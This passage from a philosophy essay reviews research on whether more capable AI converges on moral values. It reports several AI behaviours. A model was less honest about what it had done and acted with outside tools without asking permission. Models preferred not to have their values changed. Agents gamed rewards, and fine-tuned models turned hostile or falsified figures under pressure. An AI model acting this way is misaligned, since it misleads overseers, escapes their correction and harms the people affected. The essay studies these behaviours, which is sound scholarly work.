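Dung argues that present methods already separate skill from goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a score from a reward function its designers chose, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Designers can change the reward function without changing the learning method, so Dung concludes that they can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including one as simple as the score in a video game. Some game-playing systems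 have found ways to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended, and their skill did not correct the mistake in the reward.

Dung uses an undemanding notion of a goal, on which attributing a goal to a system describes a pattern in its behaviour. The reward function then seems to determine the system's final goal. This inference is open to doubt, because training rewards successful behaviour whatever produced it. If every coin in a game is at the right-hand end of the level, a system might learn to go right rather than to look for coins. But this doesn't support moral convergence, since it is another way for a skilled system to end up with a goal that nobody intended.

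Dung acknowledges several limits to this argument. A system can't learn if rewards come too rarely. It is also unclear whether many different reward functions could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems. Training on a game score can produce a champion player, but perhaps only rewards that involve cooperating with people could produce a machine able to run a company. General ability would then indirectly restrict a system's goals, much as Railton's claim that moral and intellectual abilities develop together would suggest. Finally, the argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways. If a system only learned to imitate examples, its final goal would be harder to identify, and some philosophers deny that it could have one.

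### Preferences that become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula predicted each model's choices as well as possible:

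*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ).

Φ converts the scaled difference in utility into a probability. If *x* has an average utility one unit higher than *y*, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent that model's preferences are.

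Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model's preferences are incoherent if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues call "utility convergence".

Some of the preferences that the models converged on were not moral ones, so this is not clearly the convergence that moral realists hope for. The models' preferences among 150 US policy proposals were similar and leaned left. More capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. They were also more averse to future changes in their own values, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. GPT-4o's preferences were coherent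 but not impartial. Its fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' utilities converge because their pretraining data overlap.

The study mostly recorded stated choices between imagined outcomes, not behavior. These choices may also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently when their deployment context changes.

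Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect how well models work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

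The models could do better work, since the versions they wrote when told to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Their writing was worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the models' behaviour in this experiment seems to have followed their training more closely than their own rankings.

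*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied conduct more directly by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models largely agreed about which types of question to answer, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed less about professional tasks, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6.

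The preferences that all 20 models shared were hardly signs of moral insight. The models tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement or whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. They also tended to avoid tedious work, even though developers often reward models for doing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that training objectives do not easily explain many of the preferences, but the models could have picked them up from the text they all learned from.

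### Narrow training with broad effects

If a model had reasoned its way to its moral views, we would not expect further training without any moral arguments to change them much. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it in three families of models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even a very small adjustment to a model's parameters could be enough. The affected models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

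The effect varies across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's internal activity on a question can help predict how badly the model will answer it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out patterns the model already had. Human writing contains villains as well as decent people, and a model that learns to write dangerous code may start to imitate the villains more generally.

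Writing insecure code is a narrow kind of conduct, and a model's answers to open-ended questions show the attitudes it expresses, not what it would do. The results suggest that a model's values are connected, so that making one worse can make others worse too. Railton might welcome that, but his argument depends on values being connected to *intelligence*, and these experiments do not show that the models became less intelligent.

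### Whether scale and reasoning improve moral judgement

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models up to 10,000 dilemmas each about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Takemoto measured how much nine factors, such as age and the number of people at risk, affected each model's choices, and compared the results with those of human volunteers from around the world. The distance *D* between a model and the human average fell with model size *S* roughly as

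*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to the human average, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models. But the nine factors include sex, social status and physical fitness, so a model could get closer to the human average by copying human prejudices.

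Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that more capable models differed more from a human average. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. More capable models put more weight on care, fairness and liberty, and less on loyalty and authority. The two findings are compatible because the studies asked about different things and surveyed different people. Whether this difference is a moral improvement depends on whether loyalty and authority matter as much as Americans think. Models from the same company also tended to give similar ratings, which post-training could explain, although Kirgis could not establish the cause.

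Madur (2026) tested reasoning more directly in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, giving five leading models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning modes on and off. Agreement across all the scenarios was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reasoning may have increased agreement more in the 21 scenarios that had divided the models. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. For comparison, four pairs agree when the models split three to two, and six agree when they split four to one. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. Reasoning also led one model to dissent in four of the 79 scenarios on which all five had agreed.

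In three of the five models, reasoning made verdicts more consistent across cases that differed only in a person's race, religion or other background. This improved their judgement, because such differences are often irrelevant. But Madur warns that the models had almost certainly seen the classic dilemmas in training, so agreement on easy cases may come from memory.

Reasoning can also make a model easier to sway. In an experiment in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), the older model GPT-4o gave way to pressure from a supposed moral authority about 10 per cent of the time in the baseline condition, 32 per cent when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, and 56 per cent when it could reason at length. Like the other studies of scale and reasoning, this one measured verdicts rather than conduct.

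### Acting against a stated judgement

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' moral explanations on a scale psychologists use to measure people's moral development. The explanations clustered at the highest stages regardless of model size, while most human adults score lower. Some models gave these sophisticated explanations for much less sophisticated choices. The choices were answers to dilemmas, so, like the explanations, they are only indirect evidence of how the models would act.

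*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared judgement and action in 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for Dana's job depends on getting the wait below 30 minutes. When asked as an observer, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should record the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

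The scenarios were selected because the model sometimes gave in to pressure. In 19 per cent of them, OLMo-3 usually chose the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the versions without the pressure. The difference in these counts was statistically borderline, but a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, confirmed it.

Post-training affected this gap between judgement and action. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1. Pressure widened the gap by about 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model but had no detectable effect on it in Ai2's. Since both models started with the same parameters, pretraining alone did not determine whether a model would act on its judgement.

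Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved OLMo-3 and Meta's model back towards their own judgements. But in other scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule rather than protecting that person. Reasoning seems to have made these models more obedient to stated rules, which is better only if the rules are good. All the models were fairly small, and their "actions" were choices of a lettered option.

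In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a much more capable system, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

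The case is evidence against the view that every gain in capability improves conduct. It doesn't show that greater capability caused the deception, because OpenAI may have changed several things between the two models. It also doesn't show that Astra had an immoral final goal, since a system whose only goal was to finish its assigned task might also overstep its permissions and hide its failures. According to Zeff, OpenAI planned to work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

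### An experiment to separate reasoning from training

To find out whether reasoning produces moral agreement, researchers would need models that start with different moral views and have not had the same moral training. Some of the materials exist, including the models listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), whose training text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used one of these models, trained on 260 billion words and word fragments published in English before 1930, to collect moral verdicts on 12 questions. People then tried to predict the verdicts.

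An experiment on convergence could work as follows:

1. Train several groups of models on separate bodies of text, each from a society with a different moral outlook. Train another group on invented text whose characters care only about paperclips.
2. Improve every model's reasoning with mathematics, logic and planning problems that have checkable answers. Do not reward any model for good behaviour.
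3. Give the models unfamiliar moral cases. Record each model's verdict when it answers at once, after it reasons about the case, and after it reasons for equally long about something unrelated.
4. Place the models in simulated tasks in which they can score higher by harming someone, and record what they do.
5. Give copies of all the models the same moral training, and repeat the tests.

Suppose models from different groups disagree about 60 of 100 cases when they answer immediately, 55 after unrelated reasoning and 30 after moral reasoning. Moral reasoning would then have removed 25 more disagreements than unrelated reasoning. If copies with the same moral training disagree about only 10 cases when they answer immediately, sharing that training would have removed 50. Researchers could repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether the effect of reasoning grows with capability.

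| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups reach moral verdicts by reasoning and act on them | Reasoning can produce moral motivation in systems of this kind |
| All groups reach moral verdicts by reasoning but do not act on them | Reasoning affects judgement without supplying a motive |
| Only the groups trained on human text come to agree | Reasoning draws on concerns that human societies share |
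| The groups agree only after the same moral training | Training produces the agreement |

The paperclip group matters because writers in nearly every society praise kindness to children and condemn some killings. Models trained on historical texts could converge by developing these shared ideas, and that would be weak evidence about an agent that never had them. The researchers would also have to check what the groups agreed on, since reasoning might lead them all to approve of something terrible.

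Old text is scarce, which limits the size of the models. The largest on the 1913 paper's list has only 13 billion parameters. Later moral ideas could enter through modern introductions and footnotes, or through examples that modern people write to teach a model to follow instructions. The invented text would be the hardest part to get right, because it would have to describe people well enough for a model to understand what killing a person involves, without ever suggesting that anyone should object to it.
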